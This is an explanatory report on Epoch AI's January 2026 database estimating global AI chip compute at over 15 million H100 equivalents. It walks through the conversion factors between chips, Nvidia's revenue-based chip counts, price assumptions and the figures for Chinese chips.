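# Epoch AI's estimate of global AI compute at 15 million H100 equivalents

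## What Epoch AI published in January 2026

On 8 January 2026 the research nonprofit Epoch AI released a free database that combines fragmentary public data on the supply of AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models. The world's supply of these chips limits how much AI anyone can build or use. The database gives quarterly estimates of how many AI chips the largest designers sold or delivered, and how much computing power those chips had. The total came to more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which means that at peak speed the chips could do more arithmetic than 15 million of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

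### AI chips and why their number matters

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers an enormous number of times. An AI chip does many of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does comparatively few. Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics processors, so people still call them GPUs. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia's H100 can do about a million billion 16-bit operations a second. It cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

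AI chips do two main jobs, training and inference. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through a model, measures its errors, slightly adjusts the model's numbers and repeats, often for weeks on thousands of chips at once. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code. It continues for as long as people use the model, and it grows with the number of users and the length of the output they request. Most AI chips can do either job, so a developer with a fixed stock has to divide it between training, inference and the experiments that lead to the next model. A count of chips sold does not measure how developers divide their chips among these uses.

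The count still matters for AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power (or "compute") used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth came from better chips, and the rest from developers using more chips in parallel and training for longer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) put the 2026 capital spending plans of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure.

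Governments have their own reason to count chips, because they regulate AI partly through access to and use of compute. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop at a border, unlike ideas for better training methods. Few companies are involved in supplying them, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading-edge ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments attach legal requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

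Rules like these are hard to judge without a total to measure against. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) describes another use, testing whether sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would leave fewer chips for American customers.

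### Epoch AI and its database

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and $5 million of spending for 2025, when it left its fiscal sponsor and became an independent nonprofit.

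Epoch AI is funded mostly by philanthropy, and mostly by one donor, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $48 million since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Google is one of the companies whose chips it counts. It keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

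Epoch takes no positions on policy and says it seeks full editorial independence over what it publishes. But its disclosure has fallen short before. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that contributors to FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, had learned of OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Readers don't have to take the chip data entirely on trust, because Epoch publishes its figures and assumptions, along with the code for its Nvidia, AMD and Google estimates.

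At launch, the database covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch left out smaller designers, reasoning that these five account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now includes the Chinese designer Cambricon. Anyone may download the data and reuse it with credit.

Each row covers one chip model in one quarter. Epoch AI groups the H100 with the closely related H200, and in the late January version their row for the last quarter of 2023 lists 422,172 chips, a range of 355,867 to 500,558, and a cost of about $10.6 billion. The estimates are not accurate to six digits. Epoch AI leaves some figures unrounded only because they add up slightly better that way.

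Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* led with the total of more than 15 million H100e. At full power, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. Buyers were spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on the chips, not counting networks or buildings. Nvidia's sales had shifted to a new generation within the year, and one new chip, the B300, made up most of the computing capacity the company was selling.

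That last finding circulated in two versions. The Decoder's news report, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, states that the B300 brings in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and that the H100's share has fallen below ten percent. A new chip that does more arithmetic per dollar will have a larger share of capacity than of revenue, so anyone who quotes the finding should specify which share they mean.

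Epoch AI estimates that the five designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025, more than the 15 million H100e figure because many of the chips are much less powerful than an H100. Google's TPU v5e, for example, counts as about a fifth of an H100 in the database.

### Why the number has to be an estimate

Most sellers do not publish how many AI chips they sell. Nvidia comes closest. It reports quarterly revenue from AI computing products and has stated total shipments for its two recent generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell (which includes the B300), but it does not consistently break down its sales by chip. AMD reports one revenue figure for its data center business, which includes both AI chips and ordinary server processors.

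Google's chips are harder to count because it uses its TPUs itself or rents them to cloud customers, and it does not disclose how many it has. The best financial evidence is in the accounts of Broadcom, the chip company that handles their production. For Huawei, Epoch depends on outside analysts, whose estimates vary widely. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) report figures for 2025 ranging from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They suspect that the low figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

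Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The revisions after launch were of a similar size. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% three weeks after the release. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Anyone citing the database should therefore give the date of the version they used.

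### The estimate of February 2025

In a narrower estimate from February 2025, Epoch AI put the installed computing power of Nvidia's data center chips at about 4 million H100e, using data through the end of 2024.

Epoch started from a list of known AI data centers and the chips in each. It multiplied those chips by their prices and compared the total with Nvidia's data center revenue. The known sites accounted for only about a fifth of that revenue. Epoch then scaled up the known chips to match the revenue, assuming the missing sites held the same mix of chip models. Finally, it subtracted chips that would have failed by then, assuming an average life of five years. The resulting estimate was 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹.

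The February figure of 4 million covers only Nvidia, so comparing it with the 15 million total doesn't show that the world's AI compute nearly quadrupled in a year. According to the later data, the other four designers had already delivered about 2 million H100e between them by the end of 2024.

The February figure also leaves out failed chips and allows three months between a chip's sale and its first use. The January 2026 total includes every chip that a designer has delivered since the data begin, installed or not, but Nvidia's data begin only in 2022. Epoch measured 16-bit operations in 2025 and 8-bit operations in 2026, but this barely changes how most chips compare with an H100.

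A fairer comparison covers only Nvidia chips through the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's database, these add up to about 4.2 million H100e, excluding the B200, a Blackwell chip that had only just begun to ship and that the February estimate did not include. This total is very close to the February estimate of 4 million, partly by luck. The February estimate includes chips from before 2022, which raises it, and omits chips Nvidia shipped in the last three months of 2024, which lowers it.

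The comparison is cleaner for the Hopper generation, since none of it predates 2022. The February method gave about 3.0 million H100e of Hopper chips. The database has 3.9 million, or 3.1 million without the final quarter's shipments. The two methods agree, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both rely on Nvidia's reported revenue and on estimates of what its chips cost. If Epoch had the prices wrong in the same direction both times, the two results would still match.

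In Epoch AI's later data, Google's TPUs from late 2022 to the end of 2024 total about 0.9 million H100e, less than a quarter of the Nvidia figure. This overturned Epoch AI's February 2025 suggestion that TPUs might provide about as much computing power as Nvidia's chips.

### From company accounts to a world total

For a chip whose seller reports revenue, the calculation fits on one line:

H100e = (revenue from the chip ÷ average price) × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

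Almost all the difficulty lies in finding the inputs. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a unit, so that strong and weak chips can go into the same sum.
2. Take each seller's revenue for a quarter, remove networking equipment and other products, and split what remains among the chip models on sale.
3. Divide by the average price of each model to get a number of chips. Google's price is not public, so Epoch builds it up from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin.
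4. Where no usable revenue figure exists, as with Amazon and Huawei, work from company disclosures, known data centers and analysts' counts.
5. Convert every count into H100e and add them up. Where the inputs are uncertain, repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from their plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) to see how far the result moves.
6. Compare the result with what companies have disclosed, such as Nvidia's statements about its total shipments. For Hopper chips this is not an independent check, because Epoch raised its price assumptions partly in response to those statements.
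7. Only then turn the total into electricity, growth rates, shares for each owner, or capacity to run models.

AMD's second quarter of 2024 provides a small example of the calculation. AMD reported $2.83 billion of data center revenue, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that sales of the MI300 line of AI chips had passed $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips made up about 36% of the data center revenue, which also comes to roughly $1 billion. It puts the price of the main model, the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000, so $1 billion would buy about 67,000 to 100,000 chips.

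The database lists about 81,000 MI300Xs for that quarter. Each has a peak rate about 1.3 times that of an H100, so together they count as roughly 107,000 H100e. Epoch's 90% interval for the number of chips runs from 63,000 to 103,000, which is only slightly wider than the range that uncertainty about the price alone produces.

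## Converting different chips into H100 equivalents

The factor of 1.3 that turned AMD's MI300X chips into H100 equivalents came from specification sheets. The same calculation works for any chip with a known peak rate:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's peak dense 8-bit operations per second)

Every conversion divides by 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, the figure the cloud company Spheron lists for the H100 in its usual server form.

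### What "8-bit" and "dense" mean

A bit is a single 0 or 1. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, compared with about 65,000 for 16 bits, so it has to round much more coarsely. But it has less data to move and simpler multiplications to do, and its peak rate usually doubles when the number of bits per number is halved. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, AI developers have been moving to lower-precision formats.

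An 8-bit number can be a whole number (INT8) or a floating-point number (FP8), which uses some of its bits to set the scale. Some chips are much faster with one format than the other. Epoch AI's hardware database has a field for a chip's highest rate in any format of 8 bits or wider, and this is the rate to use.

This rule makes a large difference for some chips. Google Cloud rates the TPU v6e at 1,836 trillion INT8 operations a second, but Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the same chip at only 918 trillion in FP8, so it counts as 0.93 of an H100 in INT8 and 0.46 in FP8. Nvidia's B300 would count as less than a tenth of an H100 in INT8, but it counts as more than two in FP8. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that Nvidia gave up INT8 speed on this chip for faster 4-bit arithmetic.

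"Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's recent chips also have a sparse mode, which doubles the peak rate by skipping the zeros when two of every four numbers in a model are zero. Specification sheets often list the sparse rate, but it overstates how fast the chip can run ordinary models, which do not have zeros in that pattern.

For example, a GB300 rack holds 72 B300s, and Nvidia gives the rack's FP8 rate as 720,000 trillion operations a second with sparsity.

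- 720,000 ÷ 72 = 10,000 trillion per chip, sparse
- 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 trillion per chip, dense
- 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53 H100e per chip
- 72 × 2.53 = 182 H100e per rack

The second step is easy to get wrong because Nvidia's pages are inconsistent. For the eight-chip version of the B300, Nvidia marks the FP8 rate as sparse and says the dense rate is half that. But on its page for the DGX GB300 system, Nvidia labels the same 720,000 trillion operations per second "without sparsity".

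The DGX label must be wrong. Nvidia lists the older GB200 rack with the same FP8 rate and a dense 4-bit rate of 720,000 trillion, and that generation does dense 8-bit arithmetic at half its dense 4-bit speed. The engineer Glenn Lockwood also lists the GB300's chips at 5,000 trillion dense and 10,000 trillion sparse. Using the DGX label would double the estimated compute of every B300. The comparison table in Tom's Hardware seems to contain a similar error, since it lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion FP8 operations a second, apparently a dense rate, and the B300 at 10,000 trillion, apparently a sparse one.

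### The conversion table

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| B200, eight-chip server | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| B200, GB200 rack | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 | 0.93 |
| TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.33 |
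| Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Trainium3 | 2,517 | 1.27 |
| Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 |

The rates for the B200, B300, TPUs and Trainiums come from their makers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published the Trainium rates in *Trainium2 Architecture* and *Trainium3 Architecture*. The H200 has the same rate as the H100 because it differs mainly in having more memory. The rate for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, is derived from an analyst figure that Epoch AI quotes. The table uses Epoch's own assumptions for the Chinese chips.

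The B200 and B300 each have two rows because Nvidia rates them about 10% higher in its large racks than in eight-chip servers. Epoch AI applies the rack rating to all of them, reasoning that most Blackwell chips go into racks. This slightly overstates the compute of the chips that don't.

### Does it matter that the unit uses 8 bits?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says it uses 8-bit rates because developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference, and the major AI labs also train with them. It adds that the choice makes no difference in most cases, because a chip's peak rate usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls. If every chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, the ratio between any two chips' speeds stays the same.

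Recalculating the ratios is a simple way to test this. At 16 bits the divisor is 989 trillion, the H100's rate in *SGEMM-cube* (2025).

A third option is total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the width in bits of the numbers it processes, using the number format that gives the highest product. For the A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, this is 624 trillion × 8, or about 5,000 trillion. For the H100, it is about 15,800 trillion.

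| Chip | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 16 bits | By total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B200 (GB200 rack) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| B300 (GB300 rack) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| TPU v7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trainium3 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 1.27 |
| Rubin | 8.84 | 4.04 | 8.84 |

Epoch's claim holds up well for most of the chips in the January 2026 total. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s come to about 919,000 H100e at 8 bits and 944,000 at 16 bits. That gap of under 3% is much smaller than the uncertainty about the number of chips. Older 16-bit estimates therefore remain comparable, such as the one in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024).

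The claim is much weaker for newer chips. Amazon's Trainium3 is twice as fast as Trainium2 at 8-bit operations but only slightly different at 16-bit, so a million Trainium3s equal 1.27 million H100e when measured by 8-bit speed and 680,000 when measured by 16-bit speed.

Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, matters more because Nvidia sells many more chips. Under Nvidia's preliminary specifications, a Rubin chip performs 17,500 trillion dense FP8 operations a second but only 4,000 trillion at 16 bits, so it counts as 3.5 B300s at 8 bits and 1.6 at 16 bits. As Rubin chips enter the stock, the total in H100e will rise much faster than the capacity available to developers who still need 16-bit arithmetic. An estimate that includes Rubin chips should include the format used, and preferably totals for both formats.

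### The B300 gets no credit for its improvements

Measured by 8-bit speed, a B300 counts for the same number of H100 equivalents as a B200. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, confirms that 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are the same in the GB300 rack as in the GB200. The B300 has more memory, with 288 gigabytes against 186 for the B200 in a GB200 rack, and does 50% more dense 4-bit operations a second, but the H100-equivalent measure leaves out both gains. The B300 made up most of the capacity Nvidia was selling in late 2025 because Nvidia sold more of them than of any other chip, not because each one counted for more.

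The omission can reverse a comparison between chips. Epoch AI uses total processing performance, not H100e, to study how much computing a dollar buys. By that measure, a dollar spent on GB300 chips in the last quarter of 2025 bought 2.33 times as much as a dollar spent on H100s, and a dollar spent on GB200 chips bought 1.76 times as much. Using 8-bit rates with the same prices lowers the GB300 figure to about 1.55, which makes the GB300 look like a worse buy than the older GB200.

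Total processing performance is biased too. It counts the B300's 4-bit arithmetic in full, though this helps only developers whose models still work well at such low precision. It also leaves out memory.

### Published figures for Chinese chips conflict

Huawei has never published specifications for the Ascend 910B chip itself, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The paper uses 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second and compares this with an outside estimate of about 400 trillion from a teardown analysis. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 294.9 trillion. Epoch AI found that sources most often quote 320 trillion, with a range of 280 to 400 trillion across variants of the chip.

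Epoch keeps the whole range of performance figures for the 910B and doubles it for INT8. A hundred thousand 910Bs are therefore equivalent to between 28,000 and 40,000 H100s, before accounting for uncertainty about the number of chips.

The figures for the newer 910C are closer together. Each chip contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and *Ascend to Science* lists 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each die, or 758 trillion for the chip. Epoch uses 780 to 800 trillion. Mistaking the figure for one die as the total for the chip would halve the chip's estimated computing power.

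Epoch AI found no published INT8 rate for the 910C, so it assumed about twice the 16-bit rate, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports tests on Huawei's own system that can be used to check this assumption. The paper gives each chip's speed in one test as both 5,655 tokens (pieces of words) a second and 3.76 tokens a second per trillion operations of peak capacity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak of 1,504 trillion, or 0.76 H100e. The same division for the H100 in that test gives 1,977 trillion, almost exactly its official rate, so the method seems sound. Epoch's assumption was about right, if slightly high.

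That result may also explain some of the confusion about the 910B. If a 910C does 1,504 trillion INT8 operations a second, one of its two dies should do 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* uses the same rate for the 910B, so some figures given for the 910B may describe one die of a 910C.

For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, Epoch AI collected four figures that do not fit together:

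| Published figure | H100e per chip |
|---|---|
| 512 trillion INT8 operations per second (Epoch's choice) | 0.26 |
| "Roughly 80%" of an A100 | 0.25 |
| Total processing performance of 4,493 trillion | 0.28 |
| 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 0.35 |

The last two contradict each other, since 345 × 16 is 5,520, well above 4,493. The figure of 345 trillion comes partly from a photo of a slide that a Cambricon co-founder reportedly showed. If that figure is correct, Epoch's conversion is too low and Cambricon's total should be about a third higher.

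### Peak speed and delivered speed

H100e compares how fast chips could run if their arithmetic units were never idle. In practice they often are, for reasons that differ between chips. *SGEMM-cube* calculates that an H100 working at 16 bits has to do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, or its arithmetic units run out of data. Large models also have to run on many chips at once, which lose time exchanging results over the links between them. A chip's speed can also depend on how well the code is tuned for it.

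Even on a single type of chip, real speed does not rise in proportion to the specifications. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's peak rate, but Spheron reports that it makes serving Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, only 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a separate inference index, released in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

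A chip can also perform better relative to an H100 than its peak rate suggests. In the CloudMatrix384 tests, a 910C processed prompts for the model DeepSeek-R1 at about 90% of the speed of an H100, although its peak rate is only 76% of the H100's. Huawei helped tune the software for its own chips, while the H100 result came from another group's published tests, so the 910C's true relative speed may be lower.

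## Estimating Nvidia's sales from its revenue

To get the chip counts that these conversion factors multiply, Epoch AI works backward from Nvidia's revenue for every quarter since early 2022.

### From the accounts to a chip count

Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division, which sells all of Nvidia's mainstream AI chips. This revenue excludes gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. Epoch AI then subtracts revenue from networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that connect chips. Nvidia calls the rest compute revenue.

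| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| Feb 2025 – Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

The 75% in the first row is Epoch's assumption, because it had no separate networking figure for 2022.

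Compute revenue still includes non-hardware income from AI software and DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing rental service. Together these brought in about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion in compute revenue. Epoch therefore treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware sales. It doesn't count the chips behind DGX Cloud separately, because Nvidia mostly sells those chips to other companies and rents them back.

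Epoch then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what executives tell investors on earnings calls. Nvidia said, for example, that Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Other remarks were less precise. Nvidia put B300 sales by July 2025 in the "tens of billions", which Epoch took to mean perhaps half of Blackwell revenue.

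| Chip | Approximate share of Nvidia's AI chip revenue |
|---|---|
| A100 | Dominant through late 2022 |
| H100 and H200 | 80% in 2023–2024, then 15–20% in the first half of 2025 |
| A800 and H800 (for China) | 20% through late 2023 |
| H20 (for China) | 13% from February 2024 to April 2025 |
| B200 | Majority by mid-2025 |
| B300 | Majority by late 2025 |

Epoch treats sales of every other data center GPU as zero. The main GPU this leaves out is the L40, a less powerful chip that Nvidia released in early 2023. Epoch leaves L40 revenue in the total, so its model counts it as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At Epoch's H100 price for that year, this would inflate the H100 count by about 65,000 to 98,000.

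Epoch divides revenue by price to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold in each fiscal quarter, then converts those estimates to calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October.

### The quarter to October 2025, worked in full

Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, the last quarter in Epoch's original data.

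1. Data center revenue was $51.21 billion. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, networking brought in $8.19 billion of this and compute $43.03 billion.
2. Taking 97% as hardware, the middle of Epoch's range, leaves $41.7 billion.
3. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, put revenue from the Hopper generation at about $2 billion and H20 sales at about $50 million. If the first figure includes the second, $39.7 billion remains for Blackwell.
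4. Kress also said that the GB300 contributed roughly two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. That gives $26.5 billion for the B300 and $13.2 billion for the B200.
5. Each amount is then divided by the chip's price.

The table uses Epoch's 2025 price ranges for the last step. The middle estimate uses the geometric mean of each range, which is the square root of the product of the low and high prices. This is about $43,200 for a B300 and $37,200 for a B200.

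| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips, middle estimate | Chips, full price range | H100e, middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 614,000 | 541,000–697,000 | 1,553,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 356,000 | 315,000–401,000 | 900,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $1.95 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 76,000 | 65,000–89,000 | 76,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 4,000 | 4,000–5,000 | under 1,000 |

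Nvidia therefore sold about 1.05 million AI chips in the quarter, equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s. Epoch's model puts total B300 sales through October 2025 at 940,000, so by this arithmetic about two-thirds of them were sold in this quarter.

The fiscal quarter covers 91 days, 65 of them before the end of September and 26 in October. Spreading the B300s evenly over those days would put about 439,000 in the calendar quarter from July to September and 175,000 in the next. An even spread is slightly wrong for a company growing this fast because it dates some chips earlier than Nvidia shipped them, but it doesn't change the cumulative total.

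### Was the B300 most of what Nvidia sold?

Neither Epoch AI's claim about the B300's share of capacity nor The Decoder's version about revenue, with the H100 below ten percent, specified a period. The worked quarter supports both versions:

| Share in the quarter to October 2025 | B300 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Of 8-bit computing capacity | 61% | 3% |
| Of compute revenue | 62% | 5% |
| Of data center revenue, including networking | 52% | 4% |
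| Of Nvidia's total revenue | 46% | 3% |

The B300 makes up most of the capacity at any prices within Epoch's ranges. Its share is still about 55% with the highest B300 price and the lowest prices for the other chips. Its share of data center revenue is probably higher than 52%, because that calculation does not count the networking equipment in its racks as B300 revenue.

The B300's share of capacity is almost equal to its share of revenue because two differences nearly cancel. A B300 does more 8-bit arithmetic per dollar than an H100, which raises its share of capacity relative to its share of revenue. But it does less per dollar than a B200, because it costs more and has the same 8-bit rate, and this lowers its share of capacity.

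Neither claim holds over longer periods. The 940,000 B300s that Epoch estimates Nvidia sold from February to October 2025 would have brought in about $41 billion at the middle price, or 37% of Nvidia's compute revenue, and they made up a similar share of capacity. The H100 and H200 still made up 15% to 20% of revenue in the first half of the year.

The difference is larger for the cumulative stock. Epoch's model puts the totals through October 2025 at 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s, excluding older chips and the China-only models. The B300 provided only about 22% of these chips' computing power, and the H100 and H200 together provided about 40%. So the finding is not evidence that H100s provide less than a tenth of the world's AI compute.

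"H100" in these figures always includes the H200, because Nvidia never reported the two separately. At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024. Sales of the H100 itself may have nearly ended by late 2025. Epoch notes that the license Nvidia received that year to sell Hopper chips to China covered the H200 and not the H100.

### Why prices are hard to pin down

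Revenue and product shares come from Nvidia itself, but the average prices come mostly from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI uses these ranges:

| Chip | Years | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H800 | 2022–2023 | $25,000–35,000 |
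| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200, as GB200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300, as GB300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Published prices often don't distinguish between a chip and a server. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight H100s in a server cost $195,000 and the complete server about $270,000. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the server price would underestimate the number of chips sold by 28% if customers bought only the chips, while using the chip price would overestimate it if they bought complete servers from Nvidia.

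Epoch thinks the average premium for server parts is small. A 2023 article it cites puts Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of data center revenue, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled most other H100 servers. Some server parts also count as networking, which the model already excludes. Epoch widens its price ranges to allow for the premium instead of modeling it separately.

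The price of a single Blackwell GPU is harder to isolate because Nvidia mostly sells these chips in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC's estimate was $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue for Nvidia. Networking was about 18% of data center revenue at the time, and Epoch treats that as a rough upper limit for networking's share of the rack price.

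Taking the full 18% off SemiAnalysis's figures leaves about $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then extended the range by $2,000 at each end, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled". Epoch gave less weight to an estimate based on manufacturing cost. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so it would sell for $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75% to 80%, though nobody outside Nvidia knows the B200's actual margin.

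Epoch estimates the B300's price by adding 10% to 20% to the B200's. Most of the extra cost is probably memory. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, which at $15 a gigabyte and Nvidia's usual margin adds about $6,000 to the price.

Large customers pay less than small ones. Public list prices for H100 servers are around $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time, but SemiAnalysis estimated that hyperscalers paid about $23,700 per GPU for a whole server by 2025. Apple, which doesn't buy AI chips on that scale, reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for GB300 racks. Because the largest buyers dominate the average price, list prices are a poor guide to it.

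The chips Nvidia made for China need their own prices because some of them deliver far less computing per dollar. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. Those chips count as roughly 150,000 H100e. At Epoch's middle price for 2024, $12 billion would have bought about 425,000 H100s. An error in China's share of revenue would therefore distort the total in H100e as well as the split between models.

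Combining the H100 and H200 causes a smaller error. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, a difference that Epoch estimates could add about $4,000 to the H200's price. If H200s made up more of the sales than Epoch assumed, the average price was higher and Nvidia sold fewer chips than estimated. The mix doesn't affect the conversion to H100e, since both chips have the same peak rate.

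### Checking the model against Huang's figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide in late 2025 that listed shipments of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China.

The second figure, 6 million Blackwell GPUs, means 3 million chips by the usual count. Each Blackwell chip consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and Nvidia noted in small text on the slide that it was counting these as two GPUs. On that count, a standard Blackwell rack has 144 GPUs instead of 72. Multiplying 6 million by the usual 2.53 H100e per chip would double the estimate of Blackwell's computing power.

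| Chips shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Huang's figure | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million |

Epoch's Hopper count rounds to 4 million, so it is compatible with Huang's figure. The revenue figures match less well. Huang put Hopper sales at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, but Epoch's split of Nvidia's revenue assigns Hopper about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, and the count drops to 4.2 million only at a price near $30,000. Some of the extra revenue may come from server parts, L40s or software, and Huang may have rounded a larger number down to $100 billion.

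Epoch's Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and rounding can't explain the gap. Its 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million pieces of silicon, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million. Epoch adds that a public company's CEO would be more likely to round sales down than up, so the true gap could be wider.

Epoch suggests that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, overestimated Blackwell prices, or overlooked cheaper versions sold outside the large racks. It did not try to determine which explanation was right, but its published figures allow a rough test.

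At the middle prices, Epoch's 2.54 million Blackwell chips would have brought in about $100 billion. About $11 billion of that came in the quarter to January 2025, so the other $89 billion would be part of the $111 billion of compute revenue from February to October. Subtracting software and H20s from the rest leaves about $14 billion for Hopper sales outside China. If all of that were Blackwell revenue instead, it would add about 360,000 chips, for a total of 2.9 million. But that would leave no revenue for Hopper sales outside China, and Nvidia reported about $2 billion of Hopper sales in the last quarter alone.

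Lower prices explain the gap more easily. Dividing $100 billion by 3 million chips gives about $33,000 each, compared with an average of $39,000 at Epoch's middle prices. HSBC estimated $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU for GB200 units sold outside complete racks, and the calculation from manufacturing cost also gave a lower price than Epoch chose, so Epoch's Blackwell prices were probably somewhat too high. The missing 460,000 chips would equal about 1.2 million H100e at the rack rating, or slightly less if many were weaker versions.

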